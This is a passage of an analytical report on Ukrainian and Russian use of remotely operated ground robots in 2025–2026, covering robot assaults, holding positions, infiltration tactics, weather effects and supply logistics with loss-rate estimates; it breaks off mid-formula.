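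Most robot missions in Vivaldi were probably still deliveries. RealClearDefense reports 15,700 missions and 3,300 tonnes of cargo. At 300 kilograms a trip, the most a TerMIT can carry, that cargo would have taken 11,000 trips.

### What the infantry did in Vivaldi

Small teams of soldiers crossed the kill zone, regrouped on the far side and drove the Russians out. Aerial drones hit dugouts that seemed too dangerous for soldiers to enter first. UNN lists mechanised brigades, a tank battalion and special forces among the units involved. A corps spokesperson said that infantry win wars and robots go first to protect them.

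Casualties were still high. Biletskyi said that more than 8,000 Russians were killed or wounded and that Ukraine had a seventh as many casualties. Nobody outside the army has verified these figures, but they imply more than 1,100 Ukrainian casualties, or about four for each square kilometre regained.

The conditions may also have been favourable. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, told Reuters that there were fewer drones in the area than on some other parts of the front. The corps is one of Ukraine's best, and it used Starshield to direct many of its strike drones and other machines. Vivaldi was largely over before the Starshield restrictions began in mid-October, so it does not show whether the attack would have worked without the service.

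### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

Two weeks after Vivaldi ended, Ukraine attacked with 28 ground robots at once, according to the Russian military channel Voyenny Osvedomitel. The channel reported that 18 carried two single-shot AT4 anti-tank weapons each, two carried Mk 19 automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives to detonate on arrival. It said Russian reconnaissance spotted the robots, and FPV drones and bomber drones then stopped them.

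Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) traces the footage to Yuri Podolyaka, a pro-Russian blogger who posted it on 1 November. The channel's description followed on 5 November. Accounts disagree on when and where the attack happened:

- A Ukrainian news site cited by Defence24 dates it to 28 October, while Axe dates it to 30 October or shortly before.
- Most reports place it near Lyman in Donetsk region. Axe places it near Druzheliubivka, in Kharkiv region.
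- Podolyaka credited Russia's 3rd Motor Rifle Division with the defence. 24 Kanal names the 144th Division and places the attack near the Chornyi Zherebets river. Biletskyi had said in mid-October that the 144th no longer existed as an organised force.

The Conflict Intelligence Team, which analyses the war from public sources, also linked the footage to the Lyman sector. It based this on the Russian division named with the video, so its assessment is not independent evidence of the location.

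As of 6 November, the Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack, the number of robots or the result. RealClearDefense's essay of 16 November and Reuters' report of 18 November, both about the Third Corps's robots, do not mention it. Axe nevertheless calls it the largest confirmed attack by ground robots. The video, an edited sequence of FPV drones striking robots, is good evidence that an attack at least partly failed, but it doesn't show whether any robot got close enough to fire at the Russian positions or whether Ukrainian infantry were waiting to follow.

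Russian sources said the robots had no air cover, according to the *Daily Mail* as relayed by El Balad's *أوكرانيا تهاجم الخطوط الروسية بـ28 روبوتا أرضيا في أكبر اشتباك موثق*. This claim is third-hand, but if true it would help explain the result. Axe also says the attack took place in daylight.

Axe argues that the defeat may not matter much, because robots are cheap and the next 28 might get through. Whether they would depends on why these 28 failed. A Ukrainian officer quoted by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. If each of the 28 robots had an independent one-in-five chance of arriving, the chance that none would arrive was about 1 in 500. So if Russia did destroy all 28, as some pro-Russian sources claim, they probably shared a weakness, such as travelling together where one scout could see them. Another 28 sent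 in the same way would probably fail too.

### Russian robot assaults

In March 2024, before the attack at Lyptsi, Russian forces used tracked robots armed with automatic grenade launchers to support an assault near Avdiivka, according to the Ukrainian magazine Focus (2026). Focus found no confirmed Russian attack with dozens of combat robots at once. Russia has also turned old tanks into remotely operated bombs, as Ryan notes.

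Ukraine's 7th Rapid Response Corps described a later attempt, near Pokrovsk in autumn 2025, in *Pokrovsk Defenders Destroy Enemy Combat UGV for the First Time* (2025). A Russian Kurier robot with a grenade launcher drove onto flat ground close to Ukrainian positions, and a Ukrainian drone crew spotted and destroyed it.

Kyiv Post called Russia's use of ground robots only experimental, while Bidochko counts at least 32 Russian models, at least 20 of them with confirmed combat use. Both could be right, since Russia could have many models but use them in few attacks. However, Russia has published no account of a robot-only capture comparable to the 2025 surrender to Ukrainian robots.

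### Who was first?

Ukrainian units that claim the first robot assault define it differently. Khartiia claimed the first machine-only ground assault. The 3rd Assault Brigade later claimed the first successful one, in which it also took prisoners. Trench Art's *An All-Robot Ukrainian Assault Team Terrorized Russian Troops Into Surrendering*, however, counted that assault as the second all-robot operation.

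Later claims to be first are weaker. The Lowy Institute calls the January 2026 surrender probably the first to a remotely operated ground vehicle, but the 3rd Assault Brigade had reported one six months earlier. 24 Kanal's headline calls the attack by 28 robots the first to use only robots, but the article describes the three-robot attack in May. The Lyptsi assault has the best claim to be the first coordinated assault of this kind, and the summer 2025 assault has the best claim to be the first that ended with prisoners.

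### What the successes have in common

| Attack | Result | Infantry afterwards | Main source of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptsi, December 2024 | Position taken | Yes, immediately | Attacking brigade |
| Kharkiv region, summer 2025 | Position taken, two prisoners | Yes | Attacking brigade |
| Dobropillia, July 2026 | Five infiltrators killed | Not reported | Attacking regiment |
| Vivaldi, to October 2026 | Up to 277 km² regained | Yes, throughout | Attacking corps, with outside mapping of the gains |
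| Lyman area, late October 2026 | Apparently repelled | Not known | Russian channels |

Aerial drones supported the ground robots in every success. They could see farther than the robots' low cameras and hit defenders the robots could not reach. Russian sources say the 28 robots near Lyman lacked this support, and the 7th Corps does not mention aerial support for the lone Kurier near Pokrovsk.

The defenders were also at a disadvantage before the robots arrived. At Lyptsi they did not expect a ground attack. The Russians who surrendered in 2025 had already faced two assaults and a bombardment, and the squad near Dobropillia was cut off. In Vivaldi, the corps spent months weakening the Russians' drones and supplies. None of these cases shows that robots can take a position from alert troops with working drones of their own, and the attack near Lyman suggests robots may struggle to do so.

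In all three cases where Ukraine took a Russian-held position or area, machines drove off, killed or captured the defenders, and infantry followed. These attacks do not show whether the machines could have held the ground, because soldiers arrived before they had to. The robot that reportedly held a position for 45 days is better evidence on that question.

### Why the published record flatters robots

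Armies choose which attacks to publicise. The attackers publicised all the successes in the table, while the defenders publicised the two clearest failures, near Lyman and Pokrovsk, as successes of their own. Neither side has much reason to publicise an attack that stalls a kilometre short of the enemy.

Published videos can make robot assaults look more reliable than they are. Suppose a unit makes ten attacks with three robots each, and every robot has an independent one-in-five chance of arriving. At least one robot would arrive in about half the attacks, so the unit could publish five videos of robots reaching Russian positions even though 24 of its 30 robots had failed on the way. Estimating a success rate would require a record of every attempt in some period, which neither side has released.

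Both sides also had reasons to publicise robot attacks. Reuters describes a sleek media campaign around Vivaldi, and experts told The Moscow Times that Zelensky's announcement was mainly public relations. OBOZ.UA (2026) reported that several Russian bloggers used the October attack to warn that Ukraine was turning robots into an independent strike force, which gave them a reason to stress its scale. The number 28 therefore deserves some caution, even though it comes from Ukraine's enemy.

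### Why these attacks reveal little about autonomy

At Lyptsi, QOSHE reports, pilots in separate places watched shared video and timed their actions by hand. The machines did not communicate with one another. In the July attack, software helped to aim, but people drove the robots. Zinkevych, whose unit took the prisoners in 2025, told CNN that a human must always make the final decision and doubted that software could distinguish friend from foe.

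A few accounts of Vivaldi suggest more autonomy. 24 Kanal writes that robots dropped behind Russian lines moved to their targets autonomously, and RealClearDefense writes that the Ark-1 continued independently after landing. Neither explains what the software did. "Independently" may only mean that the robot had left the drone that carried it, while a person still steered it. Bidochko reports that the head of Ark Robotics, which makes the Ark-1, estimates that at most 1 percent of systems used in combat are truly autonomous.

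The successes therefore show that people can use remotely controlled machines to attack from a safe distance. An autonomous force would have to do the same work without the pilots' judgement, including noticing when a defender wants to surrender. The failure near Lyman does not show that an autonomous assault would fail, because software that needed no link to a driver might spread the robots out more than their drivers could.

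Large attacks by remote control also require many operators. Bidochko reports that each additional drone generally needs another operator. On that basis, an attack with 28 robots would need 28 drivers, plus pilots for any aircraft.

All those operators need working links at the same time. Axe reports that Ukrainian units now fit each robot with several control systems so that one can replace another. But according to Bidochko, Starlink often lacks the upload capacity for continuous video from combat robots, even when nobody is jamming it. Russia has also fielded dedicated jammers against Starlink's frequencies since mid-2026.

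## Holding ground: what a robot can and cannot do in a position

After capturing a position, Ukraine's more capable assault units replace the attackers with fresh infantry, who dig new holes, presumably because the enemy knows where the existing ones are. The new garrison then covers the approaches with guns, drones and mines, as Watling reports in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025), a study for the British think tank RUSI. To replace that garrison, robots would have to keep watch, shoot, survive bombardment, repair the position, search nearby cellars and woods, take prisoners and deal with any civilians.

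### Seven jobs

Machines already do much of the watching. When seven Ukrainian soldiers hold a position, three watch the ground and three watch the sky, but drones can see much farther. Trench Art's *Terrified & Alone, Ukraine's Few Infantry Mostly Spot Targets for Drones* reports that analysts Rob Lee and Michael Kofman concluded in 2025 that the infantry's job had become spotting targets for drones. In CEPA's *Trenches and Razor Wire*, a former Ukrainian officer suggests that a ground robot could also stand guard if it had constant power.

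Robots can also fire weapons, with a person deciding when. Watling found that Ukrainian units prefer to mount supporting guns on robots during an assault, because sustained fire from outside a prepared position draws return fire. The same reasoning applies in defence.

Robots can only partly withstand bombardment. An operator 10 kilometres away doesn't have to take cover, so shelling that would keep infantry from firing may not stop a robot from firing. But a robot can't dig itself in, and a splinter through its camera or antenna can disable it.

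Hiding is also harder for a robot, because it leaves tracks as it drives to its post and back, and enemy drones can follow it. Fighting near Pokrovsk in January 2025 suggests that a position survives mainly by staying hidden. Maurin (2026), in *The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine*, compares two positions that his volunteer platoon held there in the same wood. In an 80-metre trench that the Russians knew about, the first eight men were out of action within a day and the next four within ten minutes. A few hundred metres away, six men in two camouflaged holes held out for ten days against the same assault, while a drone brought them water and ammunition. Maurin acknowledges that this was a single engagement.

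Robots have become a priority target for Russian drones, according to one Ukrainian manufacturer. Fakti.bg, relaying a Business Insider report from November 2026, describes robots that have brought down individual drones with machine guns or nets. Another manufacturer has begun mass-producing a net launcher. Most of these defences are still being tested or are in limited use.

Machines help repair a position, but soldiers still dig the holes. Drones and robots deliver materials for overhead cover. TechRadar's *Ukraine uses new unspooling ground drones for dangerous frontline wire work* describes a robot that lays wire obstacles across open ground while its operators stay under cover. Robots also need repairs. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robot unit, NC13, refuses to risk soldiers to recover a broken machine and sends another robot when it can, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat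 Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*.

Infantry still have to search cellars and woods. To clear a trench, one soldier covers it, a second throws grenades and a third watches the sky. A drone can fly into a dugout and a robot can carry explosives to the door, but neither can reliably confirm that nobody is left inside. CEPA reports that after Russian forces infiltrated near Dobropillia, people were still needed to clear and hold ground.

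Machines can help take prisoners, as the surrender in the summer of 2025 showed. They can't search a prisoner for grenades or bandage a wound, so soldiers have to receive the prisoner somewhere. Dealing with civilians is the job machines are furthest from doing.

### The 45-day defence

The best evidence that a robot can hold a position comes from NC13. In the second half of 2025, it replaced an infantry team at a contested crossroads with a Droid TW 12.7, a ground robot armed with a heavy machine gun. Kirichenko dates the 45-day defence to late 2025, while a Third Army Corps spokesperson placed it in the summer. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* (2025) reported it on 20 November, so it must have begun by 6 October.

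Each morning the robot drove to the crossroads, and each evening it withdrew to cover. Aerial drones watched the area continuously. When they detected Russian movement, an operator about 10 kilometres away fired the robot's gun, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). The unit serviced and reloaded the robot every 48 hours, or about 22 times in all.

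The gun carries 300 rounds, enough for about half a minute of continuous fire. It can fire many short bursts at small groups but can't sustain a long fight. The corps spokesperson told Washington Technology that there was never enough battery charge or ammunition, and suggested fitting each robot with two to four batteries.

The corps says that the Russians failed to infiltrate or capture the position and that no Ukrainians died. If this is true, a remotely operated gun did an infantry team's job at one position for six weeks and exposed soldiers to far less danger. That would count against any blanket claim that robots can't hold ground.

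The 45-day deployment doesn't prove that the robot could have held the crossroads alone. NC13's commander said that only the robot was at the position, but drones found its targets, and it answered calls for fire from others. Ukrinform's *AFU showcase ground robot holding frontline position for 45 days* quotes the corps as saying that "our soldiers held the lines", which suggests troops were nearby. It is also unclear from the accounts what guarded the crossroads on the ground at night.

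It is also unclear how hard the Russians tried. The corps describes constant attacks but doesn't say how many attackers or shells there were, or where the attacks took place. The most detailed account is an interview that the unit's commander gave to the robot's manufacturer, which sells the Droid for $26,000 to $29,000. Nobody has published how many similar attempts failed.

### Robots in defence since then

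Reports from 2026 more often describe robots taking over part of the work at many positions than defending a position alone for long periods. The July attack north of Dobropillia used the same model of robot and was a defensive job of this kind, because its targets had slipped behind Ukrainian lines.

In October the Third Corps's deputy commander, Maksym Zhorin, told Novyny.LIVE that robots had already allowed the corps to cut its front-line infantry by 30 percent. Zhorin thought machines might eventually do about 70 percent of an infantryman's tasks, but doubted they could do them all, because people would still have to control the line and the robots. According to Mint, Andriy Biletskyi, then the corps's commander, had gone further, saying that infantry performed only about 10 percent of the tasks it had before drones dominated the battlefield.

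Neither officer explained how the corps arrived at these figures. Both figures could be right if the remaining tasks, such as staying in a hole day and night, require most of the soldiers.

### Thin lines and infiltration

Ukraine's front line is the best available test of holding ground with few people. A battalion of several hundred soldiers would normally hold one kilometre of front. In 2025, Lee and Kofman found as few as six infantry per kilometre in some sectors. Livingstone (2026) reported in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that by February 2026 at most 12 fighters held some stretches of 5 to 10 kilometres, or one or two per kilometre.

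The area they have to watch has also grown deeper. Near Kotlyne, where Maurin fought, the contested zone was about a kilometre deep in January 2025 and is now five to eight times that. A Ukrainian corps commander put the depth of the kill zone at 25 kilometres in July 2026 and expected it to reach 30 by the end of the year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's eastern kill zone is 25 km deep*.

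Neither army has a continuous line, so Russian soldiers walk through the gaps. Watling describes groups of two to five who carry several days' supplies and hold thermal sheeting away from their bodies to hide their heat. A command post follows them by drone and directs them by radio. By May 2026 the usual group was one to three soldiers, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026). The groups meet behind the Ukrainian positions and attack once enough soldiers have arrived. Sources in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's new frontline tactics* said about 60 soldiers might gather this way, one at a time.

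The method worked at Pokrovsk, but Russia needed 21 months and at least 170,000 troops to advance 39 kilometres. In the second half of October 2025, at least 250 Russians entered the city and began fighting its defenders at close range, and Russia later captured it. The institute's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* (2025) attributes the Russian advances mainly to months of drone attacks on Ukrainian supply routes. These attacks forced the defenders to scatter and to walk 10 to 15 kilometres to the front, which left gaps for infiltrators.

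Infiltration achieved much less in 2026. The institute found that Russia gained 2.9 square kilometres a day in the first four months, excluding areas it had only infiltrated, down from 9.76 a year earlier. A Ukrainian officer estimated in May that 60 to 70 percent of infiltrators died before reaching the line of contact, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian officer*. At that rate, Russia would need to send 150 to 200 soldiers to gather a group of 60.

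Ukraine had not filled the gaps with infantry. The institute attributes the change to better planning, strikes on Russian air defences and supplies, a renewed advantage in drones and Russia's loss of Starlink. Whether the thin line held therefore depended on which side had the advantage in drones. A line of robots would probably depend on the air battle in the same way.

A position held by robots would also depend on drone crews, who are now the main target. Russia uses glide bombs to drive them back or underground before its infantry advances. According to Euromaidan Press' *Glide bomb then infiltrate. This is Russia's new way of war* (2026), a small Russian team reportedly got 10 kilometres behind the line, to Druzhkivka, in August 2026 and captured and killed three or four unarmed drone operators. The Droid's operator had also worked about 10 kilometres from the robot.

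Because of these crews, a thin line needs more people than the infantry figures suggest. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) describes a Russian drone force covering 32 kilometres of front with an authorised strength of 458, or about 14 people per kilometre, not counting infantry. The 293 people responsible for the farther of its two zones were allocated 560 drones a day.

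### Fog, rain and wind

Bad weather helps infiltrators because it blinds or grounds many drones. A senior Ukrainian officer reported that 30 to 40 Russians at a time could enter Pokrovsk in rain or fog, compared with no more than 10 in fair weather. The Institute for the Study of War considers weather a contributing factor at Pokrovsk, but less important than the attacks on supplies.

Fog can also help vehicles. In November 2025 Russia used it to move about ten vehicles across a pontoon bridge and attack Novopavlivka. Ukrainian forces noticed too late to prevent the crossing, but they hit two tanks and five infantry fighting vehicles. The institute's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 15, 2025* calls the poor performance of drones in fog and rain a key weakness, and recommends more artillery, which doesn't need a view of its target.

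A year later the results were mixed. *As Fog Settled On The East, Russia Attacked Three Ways* (Axe, 2026) reports that on 13 November 2026 nine hours of fog halved the number of Ukrainian drone flights, and Russia attacked with armour and infantry. Ukrainian forces still spotted one armoured column 9 miles short of the contested zone, and it had no chance. Most FPV drones have daylight cameras that work poorly in fog, while thermal cameras work better but cost more (Axe, *The Winter Fog Has Arrived. Expect Russian Tanks*). Near Hruzke the defenders had prepared drones that could see through the fog.

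Weather affects some drones more than others. Vasyl Leshchenko, who commands a Ukrainian strike-drone company, told the media group Objectiv that fibre-optic drones fly in rain but struggle in strong wind. Some Russian drones land beside a road before fog arrives and stay there until a vehicle passes. Fog hampers attackers' drones too, and it helped Ukrainian soldiers leave Pokrovsk, according to the institute's assessment of 16 November 2025.

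Ground robots tolerate bad weather, which is a good reason to put them in a defensive line, but the Droid relied on aerial drones to find its targets. In thick fog its operator would have had only the robot's own low-mounted camera, at a time when more attackers were likely to come. Dmytro Filatov, who commands an assault regiment, told 24 Kanal that the number of Russian groups advancing at once can rise sharply in fog. He expects the attackers to gain ground where the defence is badly organised and short of infantry.

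### Can robots replace the infantry?

James Chaney, a US Army acquisition officer who specialises in robotics, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that ground robots supply the persistence that drones lack. They have longer battery life and carry larger loads than drones, and they can carry armour and wait behind cover. One US Army model carries 1,000 pounds and runs for up to 72 hours without resupply.

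The Droid's 48 hours between services support Chaney's view of endurance, but its nightly withdrawals and 300 rounds fall short of the "continuous presence" that Chaney attributes to ground robots. Chaney claims only that robots will help crewed forces move and hold ground, not replace them, so the disagreement with the sceptics is smaller than it first appears.

Robert Tollast, a land-warfare expert at RUSI, told Kottasová and colleagues that ground robots would probably struggle to hold territory, and compared them to tanks without infantry. The comparison fits because a tank can dominate open ground, but soldiers who get close can attack it from where its crew can't see or shoot. In clear weather, drones overhead reveal much of what the crew can't see, but they reveal much less in fog, woods or buildings.

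Kirichenko, writing for the Atlantic Council, similarly argues that soldiers have to clear and hold ground when small Russian groups get into towns. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, said in October 2026 that machines able to replace infantry completely existed mainly as concepts and promotional demonstrations, according to UA.News' *Syrsky explained why drones still cannot replace infantry on the front lines*. The evidence suggests, as they argue, that soldiers are still needed to search buildings and that machines can't yet replace infantry along a whole front. But it doesn't show that a robot can never replace the soldiers at a particular crossroads.

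Others expect sensors, mines and remote fire to remove the need for anyone in the position. Livingstone reports that Ukraine is already replacing infantry with such systems in many places, and smart mines would extend the approach. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, argued in February 2026 that Russia could no longer advance if it lost more than 200 soldiers per square kilometre. Its losses in Donetsk region were 156 per square kilometre.

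Maurin's trench supports this side. Ukrainian fire destroyed the Russian infantry who finally occupied it, so the Russians gained little from taking it. But the six men in the hidden holes had helped by reporting targets and delaying the attackers, which is an argument for keeping a few people forward.

Pokrovsk is the main evidence against relying on remote fire. President Zelensky put Russian casualties at 25,000 in October 2025 alone, mostly around the city, yet Russian forces kept attacking and eventually took it. Even where remote fire stops an advance, it only keeps the enemy from taking the ground and does not occupy it.

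### Empty fields and populated towns

Few civilians remain in much of the contested zone, so an operator who sees someone moving through a tree line has few possibilities to consider. In a populated town, most people are civilians and the defender has to find the few who are not.

In Kupiansk in 2025, Russian teams of three to five put on civilian clothes, concealed their weapons and hid in civilian buildings before attacking the defenders, according to Euromaidan Press' *Recon teams are Moscow’s weapon of choice* (2025). Drone footage of the street might have shown only what looked like residents going home. A machine gun at the crossroads would have been useless against the infiltrators until they revealed themselves, and its operator could have shot civilians by mistake.

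Holding a town includes policing it. Someone has to check documents, search homes, question neighbours, detain suspects and protect residents from both sides. Cameras and drones can help watch the streets, but they can't do these jobs. The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Washington Technology that letting ground robots decide for themselves whom to kill would be very dangerous where children and elderly people still live, and that Ukrainians oppose it.

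In mid-November 2025 a Ukrainian drone commander reported that the Russian presence in Kupiansk had fallen significantly, as Ukrainian forces cleared the outskirts and cut the main supply routes to the north. Drones are well suited to cutting supply routes, but clearing a house where residents and infiltrators dress alike takes people who can go inside and ask questions.

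## Supplying machines without central depots

The robot that guarded a crossroads for 45 days needed servicing and ammunition every 48 hours. People or other machines would have to do the same work at every position a robot force held. The force would also need stores of supplies, and a large depot is an obvious target.

### What a robot force consumes

A robot force needs energy, ammunition, spare parts, maps, software updates and replacements for the machines the enemy destroys. But the army no longer has to feed and shelter infantry at the position, relieve them when they are exhausted or evacuate them when they are wounded.

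By a rough estimate, a kilogram of diesel supplies about 19 times as much usable energy as a kilogram of lithium-ion battery. This assumes the battery stores 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram and a robot can use 80 percent of that, or 0.16 kilowatt-hours. Diesel contains about 12 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, and a small generator might turn a quarter of that into electricity, or 3 kilowatt-hours.

Batteries are still better for short trips because a generator adds weight. If the generator weighs 50 kilograms, a battery is lighter for any job that takes less than about 8.5 kilowatt-hours. A loaded robot that uses a quarter of a kilowatt-hour per kilometre needs 5 kilowatt-hours, or 31 kilograms of battery, for a 20-kilometre round trip. Electric robots also give off little heat, which makes them harder to detect, according to a Ukrainian soldier interviewed for CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform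 Ukraine’s Frontline*.

For a position that recharges many machines, diesel is better than delivering charged batteries. To supply 100 kilowatt-hours, an army has to bring up 625 kilograms of charged batteries and later take them back empty. If a generator is already in place, 33 kilograms of diesel can supply the same energy. But a generator is hot and noisy, and its fuel has to come from a refinery.

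Replacing soldiers with robots doesn't necessarily reduce the weight of supplies. If a soldier needs 6 kilograms of food and water a day, five soldiers need 30 kilograms. A robot that drives 20 kilometres a day needs about 30 kilograms of charged batteries, not counting ammunition. A parked robot needs much less. In *Russia and Ukraine wage high-tech war in the 'death zone'* (Indyukhova, 2026), a Ukrainian commander said that batteries could keep an armed robot on standby for a long time.

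Spare parts are harder to plan for. Soldiers told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine had close to 200 models of ground robot and that units had to modify almost every one (*As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*, 2026). The 93rd Brigade limits itself to ten models and installs its own standard control board. Andrei Kushniarou, who commands the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, said a Russian missile or a missing Chinese part can leave units without robots if they rely on one or two makers. Buying from many makers spreads the risk, he said, but units then have to find parts and specialists for a dozen different systems.

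Bureaucracy makes supply problems worse. Olexiy Severin, financial director of a company that makes ground robots, said that units found it harder to buy extra batteries than a new robot, because the batteries needed several layers of military permission. The company replaces wheels at its own expense so that a repair takes a week instead of a month.

### One load from a garage to the front

A load usually starts on a large truck. In the older system, soldiers moved it to a pickup, then to an all-terrain vehicle or motorcycle, and then carried it on foot. Bidochko explains that each transfer reduces the amount that can go forward and creates patterns that Russian reconnaissance can detect. Robots mainly replace the last stages.

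BBC's *In Ukraine's 'kill-zone', robots are a lifeline to troops* describes a delivery by Ukraine's 5th Brigade near Pokrovsk in November 2025. A TerMIT robot set out from an old garage with water, ammunition and fuel for drone pilots. Its operator drove it by remote control into a van, which took it closer to the front to save its battery. After dark, two soldiers rolled the robot onto the ground and radioed the control room. The operator, several kilometres away, confirmed the connection and drove the robot off.

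The drive is slow and needs constant attention. Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* describes an operator steering a robot through snow and ice at about 8 kilometres an hour, then watching through its camera as soldiers collected the supplies. CEPA reports that soldiers carry supplies the last stretch to some positions in woods that robots can't reach.

Indyukhova watched a less successful run near Kupiansk in March 2026. Soldiers loaded several robots by hand at midnight, with Russian drones 5 kilometres away. A pilot drove the first robot from 40 kilometres away, while a second crew at another command post flew a reconnaissance drone to accompany it. Halfway through the planned two-hour trip, the robot stopped because a Russian drone appeared. About an hour later, an attack set the cargo on fire. The other deliveries arrived, and the commander expected mechanics to repair the damaged robot.

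People load the robot, drive the van, steer the robot, watch from above, unload it, change or charge its batteries and repair it. A person steers even when one robot recovers another, as with a model that CEPA saw fitted with a hook. The Lowy Institute's *Drone wall, robot shield* reports that each mission typically requires a team of soldiers to supervise and support it.

Self-driving software would remove only part of this work. The Lowy Institute cites a Ukrainian soldier whose unit drove one TerMIT for 88.5 hours over 18 trips in a month, or almost five hours per trip. If that is typical, Ukraine's 31,398 missions in October 2026 took about 154,000 hours of driving, enough to occupy some 640 people for 240 hours each that month. Software that drove the whole way, as the Lava regiment's did on its scanned route, could free those people from driving, but people would still have to load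 and repair the robots.

### What Ukraine's mission count measures

According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *DELTA expands mission reporting and result tracking for ground robotic systems*, units plan each mission in the Delta system, which generates a report and calculates their reward points once the result is verified. In two weeks of December 2025, 82 units joined and logged 4,300 missions. In late January 2026, the defence minister ordered the launch of Mission Control, the Delta module that now handles this reporting for unmanned systems.

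In an April 2026 speech reported by 404 Media, President Zelensky put the total at 22,000 missions in three months. The monthly counts in the ministry's *Robots at work* (2026) add up to 24,543 for January to March. The count for August alone was 25,143. Units had logged nearly 168,000 logistics missions between Mission Control's rollout and 19 October, according to ministry data cited by Defence24.

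Most of the early growth in missions came from new units adopting robots. Bidochko reports that between January and May the number of units using them rose from 117 to 230, and monthly missions from 7,511 to 14,059. So missions per unit stayed almost level, at 64 in January and 61 in May. The ministry hasn't published enough data to show whether established units have become busier since.

The counts include evacuations, but these are a small part of the robots' work. Ground robots perform at most 0.3 percent of all medical evacuations, according to UA.News, though the 3rd Assault Brigade says they do all of its battlefield evacuations. An Azov Brigade operator cited in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s war logistics go robotic in battle zones* said his unit used robots only to recover the dead, because they were too slow to carry the wounded safely.

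Robots usually carry 200 to 300 kilograms per mission, according to the ministry's *Machines instead of people* (2026). If every October mission had been a delivery, the robots would have moved between 6,300 and 9,400 tonnes. Individual brigades report deliveries of 10 to 300 tonnes a month. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 300 tonnes in January 2026, ten times as much as a year earlier.

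These amounts are large for the last few kilometres but small for a whole army. *The Emerging Role of UGVs* (Tarasov, 2026) compares the just over 12,000 tonnes that Russian all-terrain vehicles, aerial drones and ground robots together delivered in 2025 with the 8 million tonnes that the Russian logistics system moved for the war in 2024. The 2025 deliveries were about 0.15 percent of the 2024 total, and vehicles with drivers carried some of them. Ukraine uses many more robots, but it too relies on trucks to bring supplies to them. Robots have taken over the most dangerous part of the supply chain but still depend on the rest of it.

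### How long does a supply robot last?

One widely repeated claim is that a supply robot near Pokrovsk survives seven or eight trips. Wild Pines' *Operators Become Supervisors* (2026), a blog post by a former military-robot engineer, gives this figure and a cost of $2,000 to $2,300 per mission. The website *Ground Robots* also gives seven to eight missions, for robots that cost $15,000 to $20,000. Neither cites a source, so the claim can't be traced to a unit or an official.

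The blog's cost per trip doesn't independently support the claimed lifespan, because it is probably the robot's price divided by that lifespan. A $16,000 robot costs $2,000 per trip if it lasts eight trips and about $2,300 if it lasts seven. That calculation would leave out the operators, the reconnaissance drone, the satellite service and the cargo that burns with the robot.

Better-sourced figures vary a lot:

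| Place | What the source reports | Implied loss per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Kupiansk front, earlier | Robots lasted 12 to 15 missions | 7–8% |
| Azov Brigade | 20–25 tonnes delivered and more than 10 robots destroyed a month | At least 8–15% |
| Pokrovsk, untraced claim | Robots last 7 or 8 trips | 13–14% |
| Kupiansk front, August 2026 | Robots last 3 or 4 missions | 25–33% |
| Route into Pokrovsk, November 2025 | One robot in three arrives | Up to 67% |

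The Kupiansk figures come from *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”* (Mukhina, 2026). The commander, from the Khartiia Brigade, blamed FPV drones and mines for the shorter lifespan. The Azov row uses Euromaidan Press' figures and assumes 200 to 300 kilograms per trip. The Pokrovsk arrival rate comes from Ihor, head of unmanned systems for Ukraine's 7th Corps, who told the BBC that robots delivered about 90 percent of supplies for that part of the front.

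Seven or eight trips per robot is therefore plausible for an average sector and fits Azov's losses fairly well, but it conflicts with the BBC's figure for the route into the city. If the two in three robots that never arrived were all lost, the average robot would make only one and a half trips. Some presumably turned around or came back for repair, so 67 percent is an upper limit on the loss rate.

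Luck and selection can also make robots look tougher than they are. At a loss rate of 13 percent per trip, a robot has about a one-in-12 chance of surviving 18 trips, as the TerMIT in the Lowy Institute's example apparently did. Its route may have been safer than most, or the soldier may have chosen to talk about the unit's best robot. Losses also depend on the operators. Kushniarou told Euromaidan Press that some operators had used the same route for half a year, which makes an ambush easy.

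Judging robot losses requires knowing the number of trips as well as the number of robots destroyed. The chief executive of Tencore, which makes the TerMIT, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day. If that brigade moved 300 tonnes a month, as the 3rd Assault Brigade later did, it would be losing a robot on only 4 to 15 percent of trips.

The figures for Russian robots have the same problem, and they also conflict. Ukraine's ministry counted 4,073 destroyed or disabled between 1 January and 23 November 2026 (Fraza, *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів*, 2026), but the General Staff has counted only 3,213 since 2022 (Vivdych, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, 2026). The ministry's count may be higher because it includes robots that Russia can repair.

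Purchase figures are no better a guide. *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026) reports more than 22,000 robots contracted between January and August, or about one for every four or five missions. Many of those robots had probably not been delivered yet or were still working, and older robots carried out some of the missions.

Units track the relevant data, including completion rates, return rates, weight delivered and repair times, according to the Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series*. But Delta's public totals leave out failures, so nobody can use them to calculate a national loss rate. The Kyiv Independent describes the system as logging each *successful* mission.

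### Robots lost per month

Loss rates make a huge difference to the cost of keeping a position supplied. Assume that a position needs 400 kilograms a day, that each robot carries 200 kilograms and costs $16,000, and that a lost robot never delivers its load. The army sends more robots until enough supplies arrive. If *p* is the chance of losing a robot on each trip, the number lost in a 30-day month is

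30 × (daily need ÷ load per robot) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

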